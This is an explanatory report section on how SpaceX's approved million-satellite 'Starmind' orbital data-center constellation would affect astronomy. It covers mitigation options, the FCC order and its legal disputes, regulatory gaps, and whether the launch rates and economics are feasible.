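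Failed satellites are harder to keep dim because operators can no longer point them. Boley and colleagues estimate Starlink's failure rate in orbit at about 1 percent. As a failed satellite tumbles, its mirror film no longer faces the right way and its radiators turn into the sunlight. At 1,000 km, a white radiator turned halfway between the Sun and an observer would shine at about magnitude 0.4, and the flat solar arrays could produce much brighter glints.

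SpaceX said in March that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit. A 1 percent failure rate is still possible, because dead satellites in low orbits soon fall back into the atmosphere. In its May letter, SpaceX estimated that a data center without propulsion would take 1.2 to 1.9 years to fall from an altitude of 550 to 585 km. If 1 percent of the 200,000 satellites planned below 600 km failed during each five-year generation, about 600 would be tumbling at any time.

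Dead satellites stay in orbit far longer at higher altitudes, where the air is much thinner. At the same failure rate, the 800,000 satellites above 600 km would add about 1,600 tumbling satellites a year unless SpaceX found a way to remove them. Boley and colleagues therefore conclude that protecting the night sky would require both extensive dimming and failure rates close to zero.

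## Would fewer satellites, other orbits or changes at telescopes help?

Yes, but each measure would remove only part of the harm. Launching a tenth of Starmind instead of all of it would cut the share of pixels the Rubin Observatory loses in twilight from 6.9 percent to 2.3 percent. Lower orbits would leave more of the night clear, but operators would get less sunlight. Narrower rings would keep satellites out of more of the sky but give operators less room for error. Observatories can work around a few thousand bright satellites, but not hundreds of thousands.

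### Fewer satellites

Jangid and colleagues repeated their simulation with only every tenth satellite in each orbital plane, 100,896 in all, which could represent a smaller constellation or an early stage of the full one. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX has until November 2040 to complete Starmind. The constellation could therefore be incomplete for all of Rubin's ten-year survey.

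| Result for Rubin | Full simulation | A tenth of the satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit streaks per night | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Average pixel loss in twilight | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Pixel loss exceeded by one image in a hundred | 47% | 30% |
| Worst image | 96% | 87% |
| Images with a streak that overflows pixels | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Images with a satellite brighter than magnitude 2 | 0.68% | 0.64% |

The number of streaks falls tenfold, but the twilight loss falls only threefold. The main reason is that streaks overlap in crowded images, and a second streak does little further harm to a pixel that is already lost. If N streaks cross an image at random and each covers a share f of it, the share lost is

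1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If each streak masks 0.16 percent of an image, the average for the narrower mask, cutting 100 streaks to 10 reduces the loss nearly tenfold, from 15 percent to 1.6 percent. Cutting 3,000 streaks to 300 reduces it only from 99 percent to 38 percent. Some twilight images in the simulation contain several thousand streaks, and these images probably account for much of the average loss.

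Crowding also explains why having fewer satellites hardly changes the share of affected images. The full constellation would leave about nine million streaks a year in a fifth of Rubin's 108,011 images, or more than 400 per affected image. A tenth of the satellites would still leave about 40 per image. Jangid and colleagues also blame single bright streaks, but under their rules one streak removes at most about 8 percent of an image.

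Other kinds of harm would fall in proportion to the number of satellites. If 100,000 visible satellites of magnitude 6 would brighten the sky by 7 percent through scattering, 10,000 would brighten it by 0.7 percent, below the 1 percent found at the best observatory sites. With the same tenfold cut, the sphere model would give about 20 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 for every star that bright at the worst hour, instead of 200. If the satellites were also five magnitudes dimmer, there would be about one for every such star.

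### How many satellites could astronomy tolerate?

Hainaut proposes a limit of about 100,000 satellites in orbit across all operators, each at magnitude 7 or fainter when 550 km away. He bases this on the VLT, which loses just under 3 percent to equipment failures. The observatory accepts that loss because preventing more failures would cost more in maintenance than it would save. Hainaut therefore takes 3 percent as the most that should be lost to satellites.

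To find the corresponding number of satellites, he scaled a realistic mix of internet constellations from 100 satellites to a million, at different brightnesses. The ceiling matches the losses in the worst part of the night. With a million data centers at magnitude 7, the loss in the VLT's FORS2 camera peaks at 28 percent, so 100,000 would cause losses of about 3 percent at the peak and 0.6 to 1.6 percent early in the night.

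The tolerable number of satellites depends heavily on their brightness. At magnitude 6, Rubin would lose 3 percent of its data to 2,000 satellites and 30 percent to 20,000, because Hainaut counts images with severe ghosts as lost. At magnitude 5, only a few hundred satellites would be tolerable. A tenth of Starmind would therefore stay within the limit only if SpaceX also dimmed the satellites to magnitude 7 and hardly anyone else had satellites in orbit.

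More than 14,000 satellites were already in orbit in February 2026, and operators planned about 1.77 million in 33 large constellations. Project Sunrise alone would reach half of the ceiling on satellite numbers from Hainaut's model. That ceiling is less reliable for terminator rings because the model spreads satellites over ordinary shells. Terminator rings would do more damage at dusk and less later in the night.

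### Lower orbits

Lower satellites enter the Earth's shadow sooner after sunset. Kandula and colleagues cite a simulation in which lowering a Starlink constellation from 550 to 350 km reduced the number of bright satellites entering the Rubin Observatory's field of view by about 40 percent.

The remaining satellites would look brighter to the eye, but their streaks would be only about 5 percent brighter. At half the distance, a satellite sends four times as much light to the telescope, but it also crosses each pixel in about half the time and its out-of-focus image is about twice as wide, which nearly cancels the increase.

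Satellites in lower orbits leave wider streaks, which cover more pixels, especially when the satellites are large. Kandula and colleagues give a formula for the blur that includes the satellite's size. For an 800-square-meter satellite seen face-on, the streak is about 7 arcseconds wide from 1,000 km and 12 from 550 km. They still prefer lower orbits for Rubin because the brightness at the center of a streak affects its camera more than the width does.

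Debris also clears faster from lower orbits. Above about 700 km, a dead satellite or a piece of debris can stay up for decades or centuries, so Kandula and colleagues recommend keeping all satellites in low orbits below that altitude. But the thicker air lower down also slows working satellites, so operators need more fuel to hold their altitude and may need to launch replacements more often. Even with a five-year life, a population of 100,000 satellites requires about 50 launches and 50 disposals a day, and each satellite can leave a bright trail as it burns up.

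The IAU's advice to stay below 600 km conflicts with the data centers' need for sunlight, because only rings above about 1,400 km stay lit all year. At 575 km, satellites would lose roughly 5 percent of the year's sunlight during the eclipse season. The energy loss is modest, but the satellites would need heavy batteries or have to pause computing.

SpaceX plans to put about 100,000 ring satellites at that altitude. Putting all 600,000 there would crowd them into altitudes that Starlink and other constellations already use. It would also achieve less than the IAU intends, because even a low ring would be overhead and sunlit at dusk in most seasons.

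Another option is to leave out the 30-degree shell and fly only the rings. This would halve the constellation and clear the sky earlier in the evening. At latitude 30 degrees, the rings would set by about 9 p.m. solar time all year, while some shell satellites at 1,000 km would stay lit until nearly 10 p.m. in midwinter and later in summer. However, Jangid and colleagues conclude that the rings alone would still be a severe problem, because they are brightest in twilight, when astronomers search for asteroids near the Sun.

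### The layout of the rings

If all the orbits in a ring line up, the satellites stay in a narrow band that astronomers can predict and point telescopes away from. The relaxed rings simulated by Boley and colleagues leave no clear region of sky to observe while the rings are up.

Even if the satellites were confined to narrow rings, their scattered light would still brighten the rest of the sky. Pointing away from the rings would help radio telescopes less than optical ones, because radio telescopes also pick up strong signals from outside their main beam.

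Operators could undo the benefit by choosing different alignments. Cowboy Space has filed for a ring offset by 48 minutes, which would be highest at about 7 p.m., when the SpaceX and Blue Origin rings are already getting lower. Boley and colleagues see no simple answer to which layout is best, because a single ring covers less sky than a crossed pair but may be denser. They conclude that the only clear remedy is to limit the number of data centers.

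Satellites in tight rings also have little margin for error. Those in the same ring move at nearly the same speed, so the gaps between them change slowly. But satellites in the two rings of a crossed pair travel in nearly opposite directions, and the rings' planes cross above the equator. Two satellites that met there would collide at almost 15 km per second.

Operators can prevent this by giving the two directions different altitudes, as Boley and colleagues infer that Blue Origin plans to do. But in Jangid and colleagues' simulation of Starmind, the altitude steps are less than 2 km apart. A satellite that lost control would sink through the steps below it, and other satellites would have to move out of its way.

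An operator might spread out its orbits to manage traffic, which would make its satellites harder for telescopes to avoid. Boley and colleagues did not calculate the collision risk of either layout, but they cite the CRASH Clock, an estimate of how soon a potential collision would arise if every operator stopped steering its satellites. That estimate is already below three days, and they expect large data-center constellations to leave essentially no time to react.

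### Pointing telescopes away from the satellites

In *Satellite Constellation Avoidance with the Rubin Observatory Legacy Survey*, Hu, Rawls and colleagues (2022) tested a schedule that steers Rubin away from parts of the sky crowded with satellites. They calculated the positions of 40,768 planned internet satellites every 10 seconds, mapped the sunlit ones over 90-minute blocks, and made the scheduling software less likely to choose the crowded areas.

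When the telescope did not avoid satellites, about 10 percent of images contained a streak. The new schedule could halve that share but lost 10 percent of the observing time, because the telescope had to make longer moves. The telescope also had to observe some areas in worse conditions. The survey's combined images became 0.05 magnitude less deep.

Such avoidance would probably not be worthwhile for Starmind. Under the masking rules of Jangid and colleagues, halving the streaks would save only about 1 percent of the year's pixels and lose 10 percent of the observing time. The gain would make up for the lost time only if streaks made every affected image useless, about 20 percent of the total. Avoidance also failed for twilight asteroid searches, which cannot be moved to another part of the sky.

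Jangid and colleagues suggest that Rubin could point east in the evening and west in the morning, away from the sunlit rings. They did not simulate this, but they compared two versions of Rubin's planned schedule, neither of which accounts for satellites.

| Result with the full constellation | Older schedule | Newer schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Images taken in twilight | 22.5% | 25.1% |
| Average pixel loss in twilight | 7.7% | 6.9% |
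| Images with a streak that overflows pixels | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Images with a satellite brighter than magnitude 2 | 0.38% | 0.68% |

The newer schedule loses a smaller share of its pixels in each twilight image, but it takes a larger share of its images in twilight. If nearly all the loss occurs in twilight, both schedules lose about 1.7 percent of their pixels over the year. Jangid and colleagues attribute the improvements to the newer schedule's smaller number of images, but fewer images alone would not change these percentages, so the timing and direction of the images must matter. A schedule designed around the satellites might lose fewer pixels than either.

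### Dodging satellites one by one

A simpler idea is to wait until the field of view is clear. *Mitigation of LEO Satellite Brightness and Trail Effects on the Rubin Observatory* (2020) simulated this with 48,000 satellites. Whenever one was about to cross the field, the telescope paused for 10 seconds and tried again. In 30 days it completed 5,956 observations, 26 percent of the 22,662 it would have made without pausing.

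Telescopes could not dodge nearly a million data centers because the gaps between satellites would be too short. If satellites arrive at random and an exposure contains N streaks on average, the chance that an exposure is free of streaks is e⁻ᴺ. Rayworth and colleagues predict 0.34 streaks per twilight exposure from today's satellites, which gives a 71 percent chance of a clean exposure. With nearly a million data centers, a typical twilight exposure would contain about 100 streaks, and the chance would be practically zero. Keeping half of twilight exposures clean would require fewer than about 7,000 data centers.

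This rough estimate is consistent with the view of Jangid and colleagues that dodging is viable for at most a few thousand bright satellites. Kandula and colleagues say that Rubin's scheduler could in principle avoid the brightest thousand or so. That would help if most satellites were dim, but not if the whole constellation were bright.

### Fast shutters and short exposures

A fast shutter could close while a satellite crosses the field of view. Jangid and colleagues mention that engineers are developing such shutters for future observatories, but give no test results. The idea looks promising for cameras with small fields. A satellite 1,000 km overhead would cross the FORS2 field in about a quarter of a second. With an average of 4.3 crossings per 300-second exposure, the shutter would be closed for only about one second in total. If the predicted crossing times could be wrong by a second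 either way, it would have to close for about 10 seconds, or 3 percent of the exposure.

The same shutter would never open at Rubin in twilight. Each satellite takes about eight seconds to cross Rubin's much wider field, so around 20 would be in the field at any moment.

Astronomers can also take many short exposures and discard any that a satellite spoils. *Photometric Stability of an EMCCD Camera at 1-s Exposures* (2025) reports that a satellite then spoils only a few seconds of data. The camera in that study amplifies faint signals before reading them, but with most cameras each reading adds noise, so the method is better suited to measuring individual stars than to deep surveys of large areas.

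### Masking streaks and sharing orbit data

Masking works best when astronomers have many images of the same part of the sky. When Rubin's software combines images, it leaves out streaks and other outliers, and the remaining images fill the gaps. The software cannot recover an event that appeared only in the spoiled image.

The software also has to find the streaks first. According to Kandula and colleagues, Rubin's software works well on bright streaks but poorly on those that are faint or vary in brightness. It may detect only scattered pieces of a faint streak and wrongly record each one as a separate object.

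A more sensitive search for satellite trails can produce false detections. *Improved Identification of Satellite Trails in ACS/WFC Imaging* (2026) describes a program that found trails in Hubble images that people had missed. But it also wrongly flagged the spikes of light around bright stars and chance lines of stars and galaxies. The researchers could reject many of these false trails by comparing repeated images, because the false trails appeared in the same place in several images and a real one would not.

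Better orbit data would help with scheduling, shutters and masks. Hu and colleagues estimate that avoiding crowded regions requires positions accurate to about a degree and a few minutes of time, available a day ahead. Kandula and colleagues ask for position errors below one arcminute, timing errors below one second and brightness predictions accurate to half a magnitude, so that astronomers can avoid the brightest satellites individually. Matching a streak to a satellite within a single detector chip requires the precision of the satellite's own GPS.

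The public orbit files are not precise enough for the last two uses, so Kandula and colleagues recommend requiring operators to publish precise positions, with their uncertainties, and to share which way each satellite is facing. These data would help astronomers predict and identify streaks but would not remove them.

| Measure | Who must act | Tested gain | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a tenth of Starmind | SpaceX or its regulator | Rubin's twilight pixel loss falls from 6.9% to 2.3% | Nearly as many images contain a streak |
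| Limit all constellations to 100,000 satellites at magnitude 7 or fainter | All operators and governments | Losses of about 3% or less in Hainaut's model | Extra losses at dusk if many fly in rings |
| Use lower orbits | Operators | 40% fewer bright satellites in Rubin's field when Starlinks move from 550 to 350 km | Bright twilight skies, more fuel and launches |
| Align the rings tightly | All operators together | Clear regions between rings in simulated skies; no measured gain in data | Scattered light and collision risk |
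| Point away from sunlit satellites | Observatories | Half as many images with streaks, at a cost of 10% of observing time, for about 40,000 satellites | Twilight asteroid searches |
| Pause for each satellite | Observatories | None for 48,000 satellites: only 26% of observations completed | Nearly all the harm from a large constellation |
| Use fast shutters or short exposures | Observatories and camera builders | Only a few seconds lost per satellite with one-second exposures; no results for shutters | Wide-field surveys |
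| Mask streaks | Astronomers | Removes most bright streaks from combined images | Faint streaks and events recorded only once |
| Share precise orbit data | Operators | No separate test; other measures depend on it | The streaks themselves |

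## What has the FCC approved, and how many satellites are likely to follow?

The FCC has approved up to one million of SpaceX's Starmind satellites and is still reviewing Blue Origin's Project Sunrise. SpaceX is unlikely to launch close to a million soon. With 150 flights a year of Starship, its largest rocket, it could keep about 25,000 of the satellites in orbit. Keeping a million in orbit would take about 6,000 flights a year.

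### From application to approval

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC opened the application to comment on 4 February. The public had until 6 March to object, SpaceX had until 16 March to answer, and its opponents had another week to reply. SpaceX did not supply its detailed orbits or the size of its satellites until 29 May, more than two months after the last deadline.

Opponents could still respond because the FCC let all sides keep writing to it as long as they disclosed what they said. SpaceX used the same rule to send its September letter about larger satellites. On 22 September, the Center for Space Environmentalism, an environmental group, answered a SpaceX letter in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026). In March, the group had objected that SpaceX was dismissing environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering."

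SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several rules. The FCC normally considers rival applications for the same frequencies together, but SpaceX asked it not to wait for others. SpaceX also asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines and from posting a bond, money it could forfeit if it missed them. The deadlines and bond discourage companies from reserving frequencies they will not use.

The FCC announced its approval of Starmind on 25 November. The American Astronomical Society, the satellite operator Viasat and Amazon's satellite subsidiary had asked it to refuse, according to NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). The FCC concluded that Starmind complies with its debris rules and "serves the public interest." According to EconoTimes, it said the project could attract investment and support American leadership in artificial intelligence.

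The FCC approved all of Starmind's satellites before SpaceX had launched any of them. It had been more cautious with Starlink. In January 2026 it raised the number of second-generation Starlinks it had approved from 7,500 to 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest. Approving a constellation in stages lets a regulator see how the first satellites behave before it approves more.

### What the order requires

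The FCC's order is 14 pages long (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). The table compares SpaceX's requests with the FCC's decisions, based on EconoTimes and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

| Subject | SpaceX's request | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
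| Altitude | 500–2,000 km at first | 500–1,002 km |
| Radio from satellite to ground | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz |
| Radio from ground to satellite | 28.6–29.1 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |
| Deployment deadlines | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Disposal without burning up in the atmosphere | Allowed for some satellites | Deferred |

SpaceX may use these frequencies only to track and control satellites in an emergency or as a backup. It must coordinate with other satellite operators and stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

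The FCC deferred SpaceX's request about how to dispose of old satellites. Granting it could matter to astronomers, because SpaceX might then be able to move those satellites to higher orbits, where they would stay sunlit for longer, instead of bringing them down.

SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, has the same intervals of 7, 9, 12 and 14 years in its rules. These deadlines are more lenient than the FCC's older rule, which required half a constellation within six years and all of it within nine.

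These deadlines do not require SpaceX to build the whole constellation. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites. Under the FCC's usual practice, a company that misses a deadline can keep the satellites it has in orbit but loses the right to add more.

The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happened in 2027, the license would expire in 2042, two years after the deadline for the full constellation. SpaceX would then need a renewal to keep replacing satellites.

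Every January and July, SpaceX must report how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from service. These figures will let astronomers follow the constellation's growth, but not its brightness.

### How the FCC answered the astronomers

*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. Neither EconoTimes nor NPR mentions any condition in the order that limits brightness or requires coordination with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds major US observatories. SpaceX's brightness target of magnitude 7 appears to remain voluntary.

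In 2022, by contrast, the FCC required SpaceX to work with the NSF on optical astronomy when it approved the first 7,500 second-generation Starlinks. SpaceX also had to report each year on what it had done to reduce the satellites' effects. The condition gave astronomers a formal way to follow SpaceX's progress, though it set no maximum brightness. The size and number of the planned data centers strengthen the case for such a condition.

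The American Astronomical Society said that it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval and that the satellites would undermine decades of federal investment in observatories. It wants the FCC to consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026) quotes the society as "gravely concerned about the future of federally funded astronomical research."

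Opponents have 30 days, until late December, to ask FCC staff to reconsider the order or the agency's commissioners to review it. Staff issued the order, DA 26-1273, under authority delegated by the commissioners, so opponents generally need a ruling from the commissioners before they can go to court.

### Where Project Sunrise stands

Blue Origin's application, file SAT-LOA-20260310-00118, was still awaiting a decision at the end of November. Smith reported that the FCC had approved only SpaceX's data centers so far. She cited the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy group, which lists nine companies planning orbital data centers. Five are American and will need FCC approval.

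According to EconoTimes, the FCC gave little indication of timing, saying only that it would decide the other cases under its regular procedures. New licensing rules could speed up those decisions. The commissioners adopted the rules 3–0 on 22 July, despite resistance from the House science committee, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026).

The FCC (2026) says the rules set clear tests for when an application serves the public interest and describe the exceptional cases that need closer review. If effects on the night sky don't count as exceptional, Blue Origin could win approval without showing how bright its satellites would be. The rules also require operators to share tracking data for safety. Astronomers could use such data to predict streaks if it were accessible to them and precise enough.

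### Did the law require an environmental review?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but it does not forbid them from approving harmful projects. Critics say the FCC broke this law by approving Starmind without an environmental review, according to Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026). Jan Hasselman, an attorney at Earthjustice, said the law requires the agency "to consider all the risks and impacts of these proposals."

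Case law gives some support to the FCC's answer that the environment is outside its authority. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not study an effect it has no legal power to prevent. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the FCC could refuse or restrict a satellite license to protect the sky.

There are good reasons to think the FCC could consider harm to astronomy when it licenses satellites. By law, it must decide whether a license serves the public interest, which is a broad test. It already uses licenses to control space debris, which has little to do with radio, and in 2022 it used one to require SpaceX to work with astronomers. In the Starmind case, it counted leadership in artificial intelligence as a public benefit. It is hard to see why the public interest would include that benefit but exclude damage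 to publicly funded telescopes.

The FCC could also rely on an exception for decisions whose effects are entirely outside US jurisdiction, although people in the United States would see Starmind's light and some of its old satellites would burn up in the air above them. The FCC's own environmental rules offer a stronger defense, because they have long included a presumption that most of its licenses have no significant effect. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FCC review whether that presumption should cover large constellations.

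The most relevant precedent favors the FCC. DarkSky International challenged the 2022 Starlink approval, partly because the agency had not done an environmental review, but a federal appeals court upheld the approval in 2024. That case concerned 7,500 satellites, less than 1 percent of the number planned for Starmind. A court could treat a million satellites differently, but in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. Even if the critics won, the likely result would be an environmental study, which might lead the FCC to set conditions but would not by itself make the satellites dimmer.

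### Who is responsible for the night sky?

No US agency is clearly responsible for how bright satellites look. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries, the FCC licenses radio use, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private satellites that photograph Earth. The NSF can negotiate with companies but does not license them.

This gap became obvious in July, when the FCC approved a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, which wants to light the ground with mirrors. Randolph (2026) reported in *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers* that the mirror would be 18 meters wide and look up to four times as bright as the full Moon to anyone in its beam. More than 1,800 public comments raised concerns. The FCC stressed that the approval covered only one experimental satellite and treated the optical effects as outside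 its responsibility. It gave a similar answer four months later for a million satellites.

Congress could pass a law that sets a brightness limit and puts an agency in charge of enforcing it. It has already passed one law to protect the look of the sky, which bars US launches of advertisements that people could recognize from the ground without a telescope. That law does not cover data centers, however bright they are.

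Other countries have little say in U.S. satellite approvals. Boucher points out that Starmind's first satellites would fly just below some Canadian ones, yet SpaceX needed its license from the United States. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each country must authorize and supervise its own companies' activities in space and show "due regard" for the interests of others. The treaty sets no limit on reflected light. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies but does not regulate satellites' appearance.

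The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has put dark and quiet skies on its scientific subcommittee's agenda for 2025 to 2029. Delegates can share evidence there and agree on guidelines. But the guidelines would not be binding, and because the committee works by consensus, any member, including the United States, can block them.

The European Union could have more influence because it controls access to a large market. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would require satellite operators, including foreign companies that sell space services in the EU, to limit light and radio pollution. Most of its rules would start in 2030. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal, and the US government has objected to the burden on American companies. The act's effect on Starmind would depend on whether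 the final text treats computing in orbit as a space service, and on how strict its brightness rules are.

### Companies often launch fewer satellites than they propose

Filing for a satellite costs far less than building one, and applying for many leaves a company room to change its plans. The table compares the largest proposals for three internet constellations with how many satellites their owners have launched; of the three, only Starlink is still growing quickly.

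| Constellation | Largest proposal | In orbit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledesic, 1990s | 840 | 1 test satellite, since fallen | 0.1% |
| OneWeb | About 48,000 | About 650 | 1.4% |
| Starlink | 42,000 | More than 11,000 | 26% |

OneWeb cut its proposal to about 6,400 satellites in 2021, after going through bankruptcy. Starlink's numbers come from Newsweek. If Starmind reached the same share of its proposal as Starlink has, it would have about 260,000 satellites. Starlink took more than seven years of launches to reach that share, and its satellites are much lighter than the planned data centers.

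### How many could SpaceX launch?

With a five-year life, the 200,000 replacements a year that a million satellites need would mean launching one every 2.6 minutes.

SpaceX designed Starship to carry at least 100 metric tons to low orbit. In May, the company said each data center would weigh three metric tons, so one flight could carry about 33 if they all fit in the cargo bay. The next table shows how many satellites SpaceX could sustain at different launch rates.

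| Starship flights a year for Starmind | Satellites launched a year | Satellites in orbit with a five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 600 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,500 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| 6,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first row is close to what SpaceX has achieved with its smaller Falcon 9, which it launched about 165 times in 2025, a record for any company. The environmental reviews of Starship's launch pads in Texas and Florida covered a combined maximum of about 145 flights a year. That limit could rise, since SpaceX is seeking more sites and the FAA has proposed waiving environmental rules at launch sites.

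Meeting the later deadlines would require far more flights. Going from 500,000 satellites in 2038 to a million in 2040 would take about 20 Starship flights a day, even without replacing any old satellites.

Musk's timetable is much faster than the FCC's. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run artificial intelligence within two to three years. He also envisioned a Starship launching every hour with 200 metric tons on board. At that rate, SpaceX could launch about 580,000 data centers a year and complete Starmind in less than two years. It would have to launch more than 50 times as often as it did in 2025, with roughly ten times as much payload per launch.

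### Would it make economic sense?

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, told The Associated Press that a million data centers in orbit was "a fantasy." One of his reasons is that they would be hard to cool, but a radiator of plausible size could handle the heat from SpaceX's design. Becker also told NPR that many smaller satellites might work in principle but would be difficult and expensive.

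A rough comparison with electricity on the ground shows how cheap launches would have to become. Over five years, 120 kilowatts of computing uses about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours, which costs about $420,000 at 8 cents each, a typical price for American industry. To launch a three-ton satellite for the same amount, SpaceX would have to get its own launch costs down to $140 per kilogram. Falcon 9's list price works out to more than $3,000 per kilogram.

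Google researchers, whose company has its own plans for computing in orbit, estimated in 2025 that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a Starmind satellite would cost about $600,000, somewhat more than the cost of the electricity it would save. Its solar arrays, radiators and lasers would cost extra. But a data center on the ground also needs a building, cooling and a grid connection, so orbit could still be competitive if the satellites were cheap to make.

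The stronger argument for orbit is that companies may not be able to get enough power on the ground at a reasonable price. Yet Musk has said that SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts of computing on the ground in 2027, according to a headline in EconoTimes. Matching that in orbit would take about 83,000 satellites at 120 kilowatts each, and the FCC's deadline for the first 100,000 is in 2035.

Starmind could reach tens of thousands of satellites by the mid-2030s if Starship flies as often as Falcon 9 does now and customers pay for the computing. Reaching 100,000 would take several times as many flights, and a million by 2040 looks very unlikely. These estimates assume that SpaceX keeps its current design. Lighter or longer-lasting satellites, or a much larger Starship, would raise them. The 1,500-square-meter version would probably be heavier, which would reduce them.

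Blue Origin's smaller total would still be hard to reach. Its New Glenn rocket can carry about 45 metric tons to low orbit, enough for 15 satellites if they weighed the same as SpaceX's. Maintaining 51,600 of them would take nearly 700 flights a year, compared with the two New Glenn made in 2025.
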